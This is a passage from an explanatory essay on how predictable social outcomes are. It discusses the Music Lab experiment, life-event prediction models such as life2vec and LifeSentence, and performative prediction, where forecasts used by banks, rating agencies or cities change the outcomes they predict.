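Outside a simulation, nobody can release the same post repeatedly under identical conditions, but the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, came close to doing this with songs. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds," where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

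All eight worlds began with the same songs, no downloads and similar listeners, but different songs became hits in different worlds. The songs that were most popular with people who saw no download counts rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well. Songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Luck mattered more when the website ranked the songs by downloads, so the importance of luck depends partly on how a platform displays popularity.

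This is the most direct evidence that some of the error is luck, because the songs were identical and only chance decided who went to which world. (Watts also worked on the Challenge and the Twitter study, so these three results don't come from fully independent groups.)

Early luck can become permanent. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new visitor picks a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The shares eventually settle, but they are equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Before the first visitor arrives, nobody can predict the winner better than a coin toss would. If eight of the first ten visitors choose the first song, it has a 97% chance of being ahead in the long run. The arithmetic matches that for the coin of unknown bias, except that the early visitors create the bias instead of revealing it.

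Live data is therefore much more valuable here than a detailed description of the song. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) takes posts that have already reached a certain size and predicts how much further they will grow, with strong results. Martin and colleagues accept that such forecasts can help a marketer adjust a campaign that has already started. But marketers can't learn from them how to create a popular post, because the forecasts are based mainly on a post's existing success.

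### Have newer methods done better?

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) argues that the Challenge's results look different with more detailed data. The study used Danish government registers, which hold dated records of health, work, income and addresses for about six million people. Its model, life2vec, is a transformer that processes a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes a sentence.

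Life2vec used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. Its predictions had an adjusted correlation of 0.41 with actual deaths, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This was 11% better than older methods on the same data. Squaring 0.41 gives a rough estimate that the model explained 17% of the variation in deaths, about as much as the best Challenge entries explained for grades and hardship. In a second test, life2vec predicted people's answers to each of four personality questions better than a simpler neural network did, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Savcisens and colleagues credit much of the model's versatility to the dataset.

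Other groups have since used records of similar size. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* covers 5.36 million people, and *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* tests a disease model on 1.93 million Danes. High accuracy at predicting death or disease is weak evidence that grades or layoffs can be predicted. About 1% of Finns die in a given year, so a forecast that nobody will die is right about 99% of the time, and taking just age into account improves that forecast a great deal.

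The fairest comparisons test different methods on the same people and the same task. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LifeSentence*, using a German survey of 65,606 people. They further trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on life histories written as text, then used it to predict the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis.

| Method | Correct event | Correct event and age |
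|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |
| A transformer trained only on the survey | 50.4% | 8.8% |

The language model was only slightly better than decision trees at predicting what would happen next, but more than twice as good at predicting what would happen and when. Part of this advantage may come from events whose timing is easy to predict. German schools, apprenticeships and military service last for standard periods, and the researchers entered a retirement at 67 for anyone with no earlier retirement on record in the survey.

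In the bottom row, a transformer with no prior training predicted the event less accurately than logistic regression, while one already trained on a huge amount of text did best. In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, general knowledge about jobs, schools and illnesses probably reduced the learning error without adding people to the survey.

Long-range predictions remained rough. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the model's predictions of when a particular kind of event would next happen to someone were off by an average of 4.2 years. The model also gives a single version of a person's future instead of probabilities, which makes it hard to use for decisions.

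Language models can also use data that earlier methods handled badly. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. An essay might contain some of what a multiple-choice survey missed about Hennessey.

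These studies suggest that better methods and richer records can improve predictions about people, sometimes substantially. But none of them used the Challenge's data to predict its outcomes, so they don't show whether a newer model could score above 0.19 for grades.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Nobody acted on the predictions in the Challenge. But when a bank or a city government acts on a prediction, it may change the outcome, much as a trade moves a price. Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 and called it performative prediction.

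*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes a forecast as performatively stable if it is right about the world that results from acting on it. More formally, let D(f) be the pattern of outcomes that follows when people act on model f. The model is stable if no other available model would predict D(f) better.

Suppose a bank forecasts that a borrower has a chance p of defaulting and charges more interest when p is higher. The higher payments raise the true chance of default, say to 10% + p/2. If the bank forecasts 10%, then 15% of borrowers default. If it raises its forecast to 15%, the extra interest pushes defaults up to 17.5%. Each update halves the distance to 20%, where forecast and outcome agree. If each extra percentage point in the forecast raised defaults by more than a point, repeated updates would move the forecast away from the value where the two agree.

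A stable forecast isn't necessarily the one with the best score.

| Forecast chance of default | Defaults that follow | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 20% (stable) | 20% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.22 |

The bank would score best by forecasting no defaults at all. That forecast is wrong, but it leads to low interest rates, which make borrowers more reliable and so easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would have a reason to make that forecast.

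In this example the false forecast also helps the borrowers, but the same incentive can be destructive. Suppose lenders trust a rating agency so completely that a company fails with the probability the agency announces. Every forecast is then perfectly calibrated. A forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, the worst possible here, while a forecast of certain failure makes the company fail and gets a perfect score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a forecaster can be fully calibrated to the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible error.

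Forecasts have sometimes become more accurate because people used them. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* cites research on the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which became more accurate by changing how traders behaved.

Other forecasts fail to come true because people act on them. Suppose a city predicts which families face eviction and pays the rent of those at highest risk. If the payments work, those families keep their homes and the predictions look wrong. If the city then retrains its model on the results, the model will rate such families as safe and the payments will stop. The forecaster's accuracy score falls when the policy succeeds, which is one reason to follow Lundberg and colleagues' advice and judge forecasts used for decisions by the results of those decisions.

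Sometimes no definite forecast can be right, because people act on it. Suppose every driver trusts the same traffic app. If it predicts a jam on the bridge, they take the tunnel and the bridge stays clear, but if it predicts a clear bridge, they all drive there and cause a jam. The app could avoid this by sending only some of the drivers to the tunnel.

A forecaster can't allow for its own influence without knowing how large that influence is. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a forecast as an intervention with a causal effect, like giving someone a drug. This effect is hard to estimate from the bank's past records, because the borrowers who paid high interest were the ones who already looked risky. The bank could instead run an experiment, choosing at random whether to charge similar borrowers as if their risk were 10% or 20%. In the example,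 15% of the first group and 20% of the second would default. With about 460 borrowers in each group, that difference would be twice its standard error.
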